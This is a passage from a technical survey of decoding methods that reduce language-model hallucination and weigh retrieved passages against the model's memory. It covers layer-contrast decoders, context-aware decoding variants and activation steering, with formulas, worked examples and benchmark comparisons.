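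On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, SLED raised the joint TruthfulQA score from 38.7% to 55.7% and the share of true answers from 59.2% to 67.1%. GSM8K accuracy barely changed, from 21.08% to 21.15%. DoLa did badly on several models in the same experiments. With Gemma-7B, it lowered the FACTOR score from 60.4% to 36.1%, while SLED raised it to 65.6%. But Zhang and colleagues let DoLa choose among all earlier layers, although their own tests confirmed that a wider choice makes it worse. The wider choice also makes DoLa slower. Each token took 27% to 65% longer than under greedy decoding, compared with the 1% to 8% that Chuang and colleagues had measured.

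Both methods treat the last layer as the best available prediction. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates what the prediction would become if the network were deeper. For each leading token whose probability rises or falls steadily through the final layers, the method fits a straight line to those probabilities and extends it to an imaginary later layer. A token with probabilities of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32 in the last three layers would reach 0.44 two layers later. The method extrapolates only when the prediction is changing sharply near the last layer.

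Das and colleagues also choose the reference layer by its own entropy, so the choice no longer depends on the last layer, which may be wrong. On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option per question, the full method raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 25.6% to 36.1%, compared with 32.2% for DoLa. Without extrapolation it reached 32.7%, so the new way of choosing a layer added little by itself. On LLaMA-33B, the full method scored 29.9%, below the 31.7% of ordinary decoding. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) likewise fits a regression to logits across the layers, and reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA.

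Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, argue that no single reference layer suits every candidate token. Their method, END, takes a token's probability in each of the chosen layers and divides by the sum, so that the values form a distribution over layers:

s_ℓ(v) = p_ℓ(v) / Σ_i p_i(v)

E(v) = −Σ_ℓ s_ℓ(v) · log s_ℓ(v)

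p_END(v) ∝ p_last(v) · e^(−c · E(v))

A token whose probability rises suddenly in the last layers has a low cross-layer entropy E, and END raises its probability relative to tokens with higher E. Suppose two tokens both finish at 0.30. One has been at 0.30 in all four layers considered, so its E is 1.39. The other has climbed through 0.01, 0.01 and 0.08, so its E is 0.72. At c = 1, the climbing token ends up almost twice as probable as the steady one.

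### Disabling the heads that copy

DeCoRe, the method that Gema and colleagues propose, makes its reference prediction by damaging the model. Certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, copy relevant words from earlier in the prompt. To find them, the software hides a fact in a long text and counts how often each head helps to copy it out. During decoding DeCoRe runs the network twice on the same prompt, once intact and once with the output of these heads set to zero:

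p_DeCoRe(v) ∝ p_base(v)^(1+α) / p_masked(v)^α

α = −Σ_v p_base(v) · log p_base(v)

The first line is CAD's formula with the masked network as the reference. The second sets the contrast strength α to the entropy of the intact network's prediction, so the correction grows with the model's uncertainty. For the last layer's probabilities in the cities example, α is 0.91. If one city had a probability of 99% and another 1%, α would be 0.06.

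DeCoRe can run without a source, but it seems to need one to be useful. Gema and colleagues report the clearest gains when the prompt contains something to copy. On NQ-Swap, which tests faithfulness to an altered passage, DeCoRe raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's exact match from 60.6% to 66.1%, though CAD reached 74.2%. Without a passage, the same model's score went from 56.6% to 56.4% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 26.9% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Masking more heads made factual recall slightly worse. Gema and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads may not play a primary role in recalling facts.

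### Better answers or fewer refusals

On TruthfulQA, the methods often raise the joint score in the same way DoLa did on LLaMA-33B. The last column below shows the proportion of informative answers that are true, which is the joint score divided by the share of informative answers. All figures are percentages, before and after the correction.

| Method and model | True | Informative | Both | Refusals | True among informative |
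|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 46 → 53 |
| SLED, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 59.2 → 67.1 | 79.0 → 88.1 | 38.7 → 55.7 | 17.5 → 11.0 | 49 → 63 |
| END, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 58.4 → 66.7 | 80.5 → 94.1 | 39.4 → 61.2 | 20.3 → 5.5 | 49 → 65 |
| END, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 73.6 → 70.8 | 66.8 → 88.9 | 40.8 → 62.1 | 34.2 → 8.6 | 61 → 70 |
| DeCoRe, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 80.7 → 79.0 | 63.9 → 74.1 | 44.6 → 53.0 | 43.9 → 38.7 | 70 → 72 |

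The last column rises in every row, but it doesn't compare the same questions before and after. A model may have declined questions it could have answered correctly, and answering them raises the proportion without correcting any false answers. Tests that don't allow refusal are more informative. On the multiple-choice version with one correct option, END improved LLaMA-2-7B-Chat by only 0.9 points, from 33.5% to 34.4%, although its joint score had risen by 21.8 points. On TriviaQA, END raised exact match from 44.4% to 46.9%, a real but small gain in recall.

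DeCoRe can also make results worse. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it left the share of true answers almost unchanged at 89% but reduced the share of informative answers from 77.7% to 59.7%. The share that were both true and informative therefore fell from 66.5% to 49.1%.

### When to contrast, and with which layer

DoLa applies its contrast at every token, including those that need no factual knowledge. In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a mathematics problem where the model only had to restate the question in its first sentence, but DoLa pushed it into calculating straight away. Their method, ActLCD, trains a small network to switch the contrast on or off at each token. The network learns from text that labels the tokens needing the contrast, and training penalises a missed correction (−5)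 more heavily than an unnecessary one (−1). ActLCD is therefore not training-free, but it shows the benefit of better timing.

On Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa barely changed GSM8K accuracy (56.2%, against 56.0% for greedy decoding), while ActLCD reached 63.2%. On GLM-4-9B, always-on DoLa lowered the TruthfulQA joint score from 56.1 to 48.4, while ActLCD raised it to 57.4. In the same experiments, SLED had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B and lost 14 points on GLM-4-9B, so its success on LLaMA-2 did not extend to these models. These joint scores multiply the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative answers instead of counting answers that are both. Calculated this way, DoLa's original gain on LLaMA-33B would have been 9 points instead of 17.

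*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) keeps DoLa's contrast but selects the reference layer by its attention weights. One rule takes the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's. A second takes the layer whose attention is spread most widely over the text, and a third takes the layer whose attention is spread most narrowly. On LLaMA-7B, the third rule raised the probability on true TruthfulQA answers from DoLa's 56.5% to 62.8%. But on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, plain DoLa had the best score for four of the six models.

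On Mistral-7B, the rules for the widest and the narrowest attention produced identical scores, within 0.1 points of DoLa's. If opposite rules do equally well, the attention pattern can't be identifying a layer that is special for facts. Sakai and colleagues also found that on LLaMA-7B, both DoLa and the rule based on attention differences mostly chose the shallowest layer allowed. So the range of allowed layers, which is chosen on validation data, may largely determine which layer is used.

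Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, drop the contrast altogether. Their decoder, CoCoA, rests on evidence that models process facts mainly in the middle third of their layers, and on the hypothesis that a failed recall leaves the hidden state unstable there. Where several next tokens are plausible, the model continues each of them into a short span S. The software averages the span's hidden states at each middle layer and measures the disagreement D(S), the mean cosine distance between consecutive layers. The stronger variant then picks the span with the highest value of

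log p(S) · [1 + a · D(S)]

where a is the weight of the penalty. Since log p(S) is negative, a larger D lowers the score, and it does so most for improbable spans. At a = 1, a span with log p = −1.0 and D = 0.30 scores −1.30, and loses to a slightly less probable one with log p = −1.2 and D = 0.05, which scores −1.26. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this variant raised the joint TruthfulQA score by 12.4 points over greedy decoding, but by only 1.6 over DeCoRe.

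*SAKED* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of stability to vision-language models. It gives every candidate layer a stability score, a weighted sum of three measurements: how much the layer's attention heads agree on a region of the image, how little the predicted distribution has changed since the previous layer (one minus the JSD), and how little the visual attention has moved since the previous token. The method contrasts the most stable layer with the least stable one, then adds the weighted result to the ordinary prediction for the top 20 tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the last layer has the lowest agreement between heads and produces a hallucinated word, while layers 27 and 28 give more accurate predictions. DoLa would have used that last layer as the trusted side of its contrast. Li and colleagues report fewer hallucinations than earlier methods on CHAIR, POPE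 and two other benchmarks.

### What growth across the layers measures

These methods make conflicting assumptions. DoLa and END favor tokens whose probability changes late in the network, on the assumption that this change reflects factual knowledge. SAKED treats change between layers as a sign of possible hallucination. CoCoA does too, but it measures change in the hidden states of the middle layers, not in the final predictions. A fact could in principle be stable in those hidden states and still emerge late in the probabilities.

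Huang observes that a token's probability can grow across layers because of a recalled fact, an instruction or an increasingly confident mistake. In Wu and colleagues' own analysis, when LLaMA-2-7B began the name "Sun Yat-sen", the probability of "Sun" rose sharply in the higher layers, but so did those of "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen". The growth separated surnames from ordinary words but not the right surname from the wrong ones.

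Contrasting two models can amplify an instruction. When Chuang and colleagues also contrasted LLaMA-33B with LLaMA-7B, refusals on TruthfulQA rose from 38.1% to 62.7%. The prompt mentioned the reply "I have no comment". They suspect the larger model was better at following the prompt, so the contrast strengthened that reply along with any factual knowledge.

Das and colleagues found that entropy in LLaMA-7B's upper layers stayed low on TruthfulQA questions, a sign that the model had become confident in answers that were often wrong. In the mayor example, suppose the prompt contains no article and the probability of the outdated name, Rivera, rises from 0.05 in an early layer to 0.70 in the last, while Chen's rises from 0.04 to 0.20. The ratios are 14 and 5, so DoLa favours Rivera by the same arithmetic that favoured Olympia. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation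 a model acquired in training.

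## Scaling the correction to disagreement between passage and memory

Context-aware decoding (CAD) contrasts the model's predictions with and without the passage, using the same strength at every token. This helps when the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right, but it also breaks some answers that the model would have got right. Later methods therefore measure how much the two predictions disagree and adjust the strength to match. If such a measure worked, it would also determine when to intervene, because a strength of zero means no intervention.

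### Three measures of disagreement

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *ADACAD*, set the contrast strength equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, the same measure that DoLa uses to choose a layer:

α_t = JSD(p_pri, p_ctx)

The software recomputes α_t at each step t and uses it as the strength in CAD's formula. The strength ranges from 0 to 1 when the divergence is computed with base-2 logarithms. For summaries, Wang and colleagues set a minimum of 0.3, because the divergence tends to be low over the generic opening words.

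The AdaCAD paper tested whether the correction is stronger when the passage and the model's memory disagree, using two altered versions of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with Wikipedia passages. One was NQ-Swap, in which the answers in the passages are replaced. The other was built by asking Llama-3-70B each question without a passage and writing its reply into the passage, so that the passage and the model's memory agreed. The highest strength reached during an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on the agreeing passages. On NQ-Swap, exact match was 51.6% with greedy decoding, 62.8% with AdaCAD and 79.6% with CAD. On the agreeing passages the order reversed, with 88.2% for greedy decoding, 86.4% for AdaCAD and 64.0% for CAD.

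CAD's drop in performance when the passage agrees with the model's memory is surprising, since in theory the contrast vanishes when the passage doesn't change the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues compared the ranking of the 20 leading tokens before and after each correction. For CAD, the rank correlation was 0.56 with conflict and 0.57 without, so CAD reordered the candidates about as much either way. For AdaCAD, it was 0.86 with conflict and 0.94 without.

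AdaCAD's reported gain over greedy decoding averages 2.4 points across four base models (models without instruction tuning) and six question sets. Nearly all of it comes from NQ-Swap, where the four models gained an average of 13.1 points, compared with 0.2 points on average across the other five sets.

COIECD, short for contextual information-entropy constraint decoding, instead divides the tokens into two groups. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, start from the observation that the surprise of each token in natural text stays close to what the model expects. They subtract the entropy of the prior distribution from each token's surprise, −log p_ctx(v), and pass the results through a softmax. Tokens whose values fall near either extreme count as conflicting. The two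 groups then receive different scores, with G(v) = log [p_ctx(v) / p_pri(v)] as before:

conflicting token: log p_ctx(v) + α · G(v)

other token: log p_pri(v) + α · G(v)

The first line is CAD. At α = 1, the setting for question answering, the second line reduces to log p_ctx(v), which is ordinary decoding with the passage.

The conflict test also simplifies, because the entropy is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax, leaving a quantity proportional to 1 / p_ctx(v). With the published setting, a leading token counts as conflicting if its probability is more than a quarter of the top token's and at least one other token also exceeds that threshold. The least likely tokens count as conflicting as well, but they rarely matter. The formula as printed therefore detects when the model is undecided after reading the passage and applies CAD to the leading candidates, without ever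 comparing the passage with memory.

On Natural Questions, COIECD raised LLaMA2-13B's exact match from 46.5% to 47.4%. It raised the score of FLAN-T5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, from 46.0% to 48.8%, whereas CAD lowered that score to 38.9%. The largest gain was on OPT-6.7B, from 19.7% to 30.1%, but CAD alone reached 29.2% on that model.

CoCoA combines three signals. (It is unrelated to the layer-based decoder of the same name.) Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, compute the following at each step:

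D = −2 · log Σ_v √(p_pri(v) · p_ctx(v))

ΔH = entropy of p_pri − entropy of p_ctx

m = p_ctx(top token) − p_ctx(second token)

D is a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to unlikely tokens than some other measures do. ΔH is positive if the passage makes the model more certain, and m is large if one token stands well clear of the rest. With the published settings, the weight on the passage's prediction simplifies to

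weight = σ(5 · log m − D − ΔH), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and the prior distribution receives the remaining weight. Khandelwal and colleagues describe a rule that trusts the passage more as conflict grows, but D and ΔH enter with a minus sign, so the printed formula does the opposite. As log m is never positive, the passage's weight can't exceed one half unless the passage makes the model less certain.

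That is hard to reconcile with the reported results. A rule that gave memory at least half the weight should follow altered passages less often than greedy decoding does, but on Llama3-8B, CoCoA scored 79.2% on NQ-Swap, against 62.3% for AdaCAD and 47.8% for greedy decoding. On Natural Questions, it scored 49.3%, against 45.5% and 44.6%. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found that CoCoA's public code adds a contrast term and fixes the weight at 0.5, which makes it equivalent to CAD with a strength of 0.5.

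### One exponent for every method

Jiang and colleagues express these methods as a single family:

p_w(v) ∝ p_pri(v)^(1−w) · p_ctx(v)^w

The mixing exponent w is 0 for memory alone and 1 for ordinary decoding with the passage. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two predictions. Above 1, the exponent on p_pri is negative, so the formula penalises tokens that memory favours. CAD uses w = 1 + α and AdaCAD uses w = 1 + JSD. COIECD uses either α or 1 + α, depending on the token.

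Two optimisation results show what each range of w accomplishes. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_v q(v) · log [q(v) / p(v)], which is zero if q and p are identical and grows as q moves away from p. For w between 0 and 1, the mixture solves

minimise KL(q ‖ p_pri) subject to KL(q ‖ p_ctx) ≤ ε

In words, it stays as close to memory as it can while remaining within a distance ε of the passage's prediction. A small ε gives a w near 1. For w of 1 or more, the mixture solves

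minimise KL(q ‖ p_ctx) − η · KL(q ‖ p_pri), with 0 ≤ η < 1

This objective keeps q close to the passage's prediction but rewards it for moving away from memory. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − η) · log q(v) = log p_ctx(v) − η · log p_pri(v) + constant

Dividing by 1 − η gives p_ctx an exponent of w = 1 / (1 − η) and p_pri an exponent of 1 − w = −η / (1 − η). CAD at α = 1 corresponds to η = 0.5. These results do not help to choose w, since every w is optimal for some ε or η.

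The exponent at which two tokens change places is more useful. For tokens a and b, let

L_pri = log [p_pri(a) / p_pri(b)] and L_ctx = log [p_ctx(a) / p_ctx(b)]

When the software divides one token's mixed probability by the other's, the normalising total cancels:

log [p_w(a) / p_w(b)] = (1 − w) · L_pri + w · L_ctx

This is a straight line in w. If the two log-ratios differ, it crosses zero once, at

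w* = L_pri / (L_pri − L_ctx)

In the mayor example, the model's probabilities from memory are 0.20 for Chen and 0.70 for Rivera, so L_pri = log(0.20 / 0.70) = −1.253. With the article they are 0.45 and 0.50, so L_ctx = −0.105. The ranking of the two names flips at w* = 1.253 / 1.147 = 1.09. A contrast strength of just over 0.09 would therefore select Chen, and CAD uses 1.0, about eleven times that.

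| Method | Exponent in the example | Name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding with the article | 1 | Rivera (50% against 45%) |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | Chen |
| AdaCAD | 1.05 | Rivera (49% against 47%) |
| COIECD, α = 1 | 2 for both names | Chen |
| CoCoA, printed formula | almost 0 | Rivera (70% against 20%) |
| CoCoA, public code as Jiang and colleagues describe it | 1.5 | Chen |

AdaCAD falls just short because the divergence between the two predictions is 0.054 bits (0.037 with natural logarithms) and the swap needs 0.092. The correction is too small for this modest disagreement, but a large disagreement can produce a correction where none is needed. Suppose memory gives Rivera 0.90 and Chen 0.05, and the article reverses those figures. The divergence is 0.67 bits, so AdaCAD applies a strong contrast, even though ordinary decoding already gives Chen a probability of 0.90. The divergence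 measures how far the passage has already moved the prediction, whereas the correction needed depends on how far the right token still trails.

### Why large exponents change the length of answers

Every model has special tokens that end its answer, and w affects them as it affects names. Suppose the model has just written "Chen". With the article, it gives the stop token a probability of 0.60 and a comma 0.30. Without the article, it gives them 0.80 and 0.10. Both predictions favour stopping, but at w = 2 the unnormalised scores are 0.60² / 0.80 = 0.45 for the stop token and 0.30² / 0.10 = 0.90 for the comma, so the answer runs on. Swapping the two tokens' probabilities would instead cut the answer short. Any w above 1 amplifies the passage's effect on the choice between stopping and continuing, with no upper limit.

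Jiang and colleagues observed both effects. When the passage supported a correct memory, Llama3-8B's exact match fell from 82% at w = 0.75 to 21% at w = 2. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" at w = 0.75 and copied a whole sentence from the passage at w = 2. Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Jiang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's strong prior tendency to stop, but their formula implies the opposite effect, because w above 1 suppresses whatever memory favours. The answer is cut short only if the passage makes stopping relatively more likely. Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of web boilerplate, which are the unlikely tokens that a plausibility constraint removes.

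The sentence about Sudan is correct, but exact match scores it as zero. Part of the measured damage from strong contrast is therefore a change in format rather than hallucination, though the change matters to a user who wants a short answer.

### Moving towards memory when the passage side is less confident

All the methods so far assume that the passage deserves more influence than ordinary decoding gives it, apart from CoCoA's printed formula. Jiang and colleagues' own method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), can also reduce that influence. It compares the highest probability in each prediction:

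if max p_ctx > max p_pri, then w = 1 + JSD (in bits)

otherwise, w = 1 − JSD (in bits)

In the mayor example, the top probabilities are 0.50 with the article and 0.70 without it, so ARR sets w to about 0.95. Rivera's probability rises from 50% to 51% and Chen's falls from 45% to 43%. If the article is correct, these changes are in the wrong direction. They occur because the article made the model less certain, and ARR responds to lower certainty by giving the article less weight.

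To test both directions, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. They drew the subjects from DBpedia, a structured database based on Wikipedia, found web evidence for each and had a language model rewrite it as a passage. Each fact has three versions of its question, a correct passage, and a passage that names a false alternative. Since models know different facts, the researchers first asked each model all three versions without a passage. They counted a fact as known if the model answered all three correctly and unknown if it missed all three, and dropped the rest.

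The benchmark then has three groups of 400 questions per model. In correction cases, the model doesn't know the fact and the passage is right. In resistance cases, which are called wrong-passage cases here, the model knows the fact and the passage is wrong. In agreement cases both are right. The results for Llama3-8B show the trade-off (exact match in percent, with the unweighted mean in the last column):

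| Decoding | Correction | Wrong passage | Agreement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage, w = 0 | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 61.5 |
| Constant w = 0.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 89.3 | 57.5 |
| Constant w = 0.75 | 70.5 | 17.8 | 81.8 | 56.7 |
| Greedy with passage, w = 1 | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 | 42.9 |
| CAD, w = 1.25 | 44.5 | 1.5 | 41.5 | 29.2 |
| CAD, w = 2 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 | 14.6 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 | 34.4 |
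| ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 | 61.7 |

On the wrong-passage cases, the four base models scored between 15.75% and 33.25% with ARR and below 3.5% with every earlier contrastive method. From memory alone, they answered 72% to 94% of the same questions correctly. Greedy decoding with the false passage in the prompt scored only 1.0% to 5.25%, so most of the damage comes from the passage rather than from contrast. When asked for the capital of France with a passage that names Lyon, all four models answered "Lyon" at w = 1.

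The benchmark's mean is a poor measure of overall quality. Two thirds of the questions concern facts in the model's memory, so on Llama3-8B a decoder that discards every passage scores 61.5%, almost the same as ARR. ARR also answers most of the correction cases, an advantage that appears in the separate columns.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much the size of the adjustment matters. On Qwen2.5-7B, they kept ARR's rule for choosing the direction but always moved w by 0.5. The mean over the three groups was 59.9%, compared with 63.3% for the full method, 58.8% for greedy decoding and 54.8% for AdaCAD. They conclude that the gain on wrong passages comes from the direction. That holds in comparison with AdaCAD, but the direction alone accounts for only 1.1 points of the full method's 4.5-point gain over greedy decoding, and the adaptive strength accounts for the rest.

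ARR can also reduce accuracy when the passage is reliable. On Natural Questions with correct passages, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's exact match from 60.35% to 48.38%, although it raised Llama3-8B's from 31.6% to 36.4%. The instruction-tuned Llama-2-13B gained 10.5 points on wrong passages but lost 17.8 on the correction cases, and its mean fell by six points.

### When an exponent above 1 is needed

A decoder does not seem to need w above 1 to correct a wrong memory with a good passage, although Jiang and colleagues hold that it does. In their analysis of a correction, the wrong token is more likely from memory and the right token is more likely with the passage, so L_pri is negative and L_ctx is positive. The right token therefore overtakes the wrong one at a value of w between 0 and 1, and ordinary decoding with the passage, where w is 1, already makes the correction.

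The benchmark results match the algebra. On three of the four base models, greedy decoding had the best correction score of the constant exponents tested, at 86.5% to 91.3%. On the fourth, Llama3-8B, the best constant was 0.75. ARR's higher correction score on that model may partly reflect shorter answers, since even the agreement cases scored worse with a helpful passage than without one.

An exponent above 1 changes the choice between two tokens only when both predictions favour the same token and the passage narrows that token's lead. The mayor example fits, because the article raises Chen's probability but leaves Rivera ahead. In the swap formula, L_ctx is still negative but closer to zero than L_pri, so w* is above 1. A strong contrast corrects the answer if the favoured token is wrong, but can introduce an error if that token is right.

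How often the first situation occurs depends on the passages. On NQ-Swap, Wang and colleagues found that CAD raised Llama3-8B's exact match from 47.8% to 77.9%, so the passages had made many of the replacement names more probable, but not the most probable. With the original passages, CAD scored 44.4% even at a strength tuned for Natural Questions (α = 0.25), no better than greedy decoding's 44.6%. The way a passage presents a false claim may also matter. Huang describes research in which models readily accepted a coherent false account when it was the only one supplied, unlike in earlier tests that only replaced a name. When the model already follows the passage at w = 1, a larger exponent is unnecessary.

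### Why the reported gains conflict

Every paper that introduced one of these methods reports gains over ordinary decoding on at least some models, but Jiang and colleagues report large losses for the same methods. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, tested them too and found that all of them helped. The table gives exact match on Natural Questions for versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

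| Experiment | No correction | CAD | COIECD | AdaCAD | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, base model | 44.6 | 36.0 | 43.4 | 45.5 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, base model | 31.6 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, instruction-tuned | 31.1 | 21.2 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| Shihab and colleagues, instruction-tuned | 41.2 | 42.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 45.1 |

The baselines differ from each other by more than most of the corrections change them. The first two rows use the same model, benchmark and greedy decoding, and both groups supplied a correct passage, but the uncorrected scores are 13 points apart. On TriviaQA the gap is 31 points (85.7% against 54.4%). These gaps must come from differences in prompts, question samples or answer matching. Jiang and colleagues match only the first line of the output, which penalizes answers that run on.

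The results also depend on the models and settings. Jiang and colleagues' instruction-tuned model writes more controlled answers, and with it all three adaptive methods improve slightly on greedy decoding. Shihab and colleagues used potentially irrelevant passages from a search engine and tuned every method on validation data with the same budget. Jiang and colleagues used published defaults, with CAD at α = 1.

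CoCoA's implementation raises another doubt. If its public code amounts to CAD at α = 0.5, the two should score the same in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Their scores match to the second decimal on Llama2-13B, but on Mistral-7B's correction cases CoCoA scored 55.5% and CAD at α = 0.5 scored 87.0%, so the two must differ in some other way.

### Disagreement and confidence do not identify the right source

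Basing the strength on the Jensen–Shannon divergence has another limitation because the divergence is symmetric. Swapping the article's prediction with memory's leaves it at 0.054 bits, so the value alone isn't enough to decide which source to follow. A useful correlation could still exist in practice, and Pham Van and Tran (2026) looked for one in *Don't Pick a Winner*.

The GRACE benchmark asks the same question with different lists of facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). One list is correct, one lacks a necessary fact, one has a wrong fact in its place, and one contains both the right and the wrong fact. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AdaCAD's strength at the first answer token was on average 0.069 higher with a wrong list than with a correct one. The divergence therefore detected some of the errors, but AdaCAD responded by following the list more closely. Among the wrong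 lists, the strength was 0.375 when the model's memory held the answer and 0.367 when it did not, a difference within the margin of error.

The damage was greatest when memory was right and the list was wrong. Ordinary decoding gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of these cases, CAD in 47.9% and AdaCAD in 69.7%. All three were right in only 11% to 13%, so CAD and AdaCAD mostly turned refusals into errors. When the list was correct, AdaCAD had the best score of any method tested. Its score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 66.8, compared with 55.7 for ordinary decoding.

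Pham Van and Tran derive the missing ingredient from Bayes' rule. When the two sources conflict, the odds that each is right depend on two terms:

log odds (passage : memory) = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

The prior odds reflect how often passages and memory are right in the setting where the model is used, which can't be estimated from a single prompt. The evidence ratio compares how likely the observed signals are if the passage is right with how likely they are if memory is right. A signal that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change the odds.

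ARR's confidence comparison at least indicates whether to favor the passage or memory, and Jiang and colleagues found that such signals separated correction cases from wrong-passage cases better than the divergence did. But both the passage and memory can produce confident predictions that are wrong. A false passage that states its claim plainly does this, which is presumably why ARR still fails on at least two thirds of the wrong-passage cases. The comparison also depends on how many tokens could begin an answer. Even a model that has learned a person's name well may split its probability between the first name and the surname.

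Pham Van and Tran's own system asks the user to state the share of passages that are right, written π here. A small classifier estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is correct, and the system adjusts the estimate for candidates that come from the passage:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀, with logit x = log [x / (1 − x)]

Here π₀ is the share of correct passages in the classifier's training data, 0.25. If a user expects 75% of passages to be correct, an estimate of 0.40 becomes 0.86. The system answers only if its best candidate exceeds 0.5. On GRACE with Llama, it scored 35.0, against 27.5 for the best alternative. The system requires some training because it fits two components of its own. It also needs a model with relevant knowledge. On questions about housing law, where the larger Qwen model was often wrong, the system scored 2.0, against 11.4 for ordinary decoding.

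### Anchoring to the documents, with outside evidence of relevance

Grounded Decoding, Shihab and colleagues' method, replaces the memory run with one that keeps the documents and removes the question. It calls the ordinary prediction p_full and the documents-only prediction p_doc, and chooses the distribution q that minimises

KL(q ‖ p_full) + ρ · KL(q ‖ p_doc)

The solution is another geometric mixture:

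q(v) ∝ p_full(v)^(1/(1+ρ)) · p_doc(v)^(ρ/(1+ρ))

Both exponents lie between 0 and 1. Unlike CAD, the method never divides by a small probability, and it favours tokens that are likely given the documents instead of penalising tokens that are likely without them. The weight ρ is the product of a tuned maximum, the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits between p_full and p_doc, and a trust score between 0 and 1. The trust score comes from the search engine's relevance ratings, which makes it the only signal among these methods from outside the language model.

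Suppose that in the mayor example the article alone gives Chen a probability of 0.80, Rivera 0.05 and everything else 0.15. The divergence from the ordinary prediction is 0.21 bits. In a biography that Shihab and colleagues use as an example, ρ is about 3.1 times the divergence. At that ratio, ρ would be 0.65 here, and the mixture would give Chen a probability of about 0.67. In the biography, ρ was below 0.2 for words such as "the" and "was", but 1.92 for the year of birth and 1.80 for the birthplace.

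On Natural Questions, Grounded Decoding raised exact match from 41.2% to 47.6%. On biographies, it raised the share of individual facts supported by a reference source from 71.2% to 84.5%. A constant ρ reached 81.2%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on adapting the strength. Replacing the documents-only run with a question-only run, as in CAD, lowered the full method's score to 76.5%, so the choice of comparison run matters more than adapting the strength. Average length fell only from 185 to 176 tokens, too little to explain the improvement. Each token took 25.0 milliseconds instead of 12.5, about the same as with CAD.

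A document can be relevant but inaccurate, so an outdated article about the right town may still receive a high rating. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the method can faithfully reproduce incorrect documents. The documents-only run can also favour the wrong person if the text mentions several, because it lacks the question that would distinguish them.

### Choosing which source has authority

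In NQ-Swap and the wrong-passage cases in TriState-Bench, the model gets nearly the same input, a passage that names a false answer. Repeating that answer counts as correct in NQ-Swap and as an error in TriState-Bench. No decoder can do well on both without information about which behaviour the user wants. Likewise, the right answer about the mayor depends on whether the question is about the article or the present.

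Agreement among passages doesn't show that they are right either, because several retrieved pages may copy one article, as Huang notes. Labels showing where each statement came from can help, but not consistently. Huang reports a test of such labels from Astute RAG, a system that keeps retrieved text separate from text the model wrote. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA.

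If the user or developer can decide which source should prevail, activation steering can apply that decision. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, ran models on questions with and without a false passage before each one. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without the passage and incorrectly with it. At the layer where the two sets of hidden states differed most in direction, they subtracted the average state with the passage from the average without it. Adding this vector, multiplied by a gain k, to the hidden state of the prompt's last token moves the model towards memory if k is positive and towards the passage if k is negative.

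On NQ-Swap, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards memory raised the share of memory-based answers from 33.7% to 56.8%. Steering it towards the passage raised the share of passage-based answers from 49.4% to 55.5%. The same vector also lowered accuracy on questions with no conflicting passage. On four sets of such questions that the model had answered perfectly, accuracy fell to 81–98% with the memory setting and 86–92% with the passage setting.

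Lou and colleagues report that the vector carries over to other tasks. Steering towards the passage raised the same model's score from 62% to 82% on a retrieval benchmark that uses deliberately false documents and counts following them as success. The gain was smaller on CRAG, from 23.7% to 25.8%. CRAG more closely resembles ordinary search, with retrieved pages that may be long, outdated or only partly relevant.

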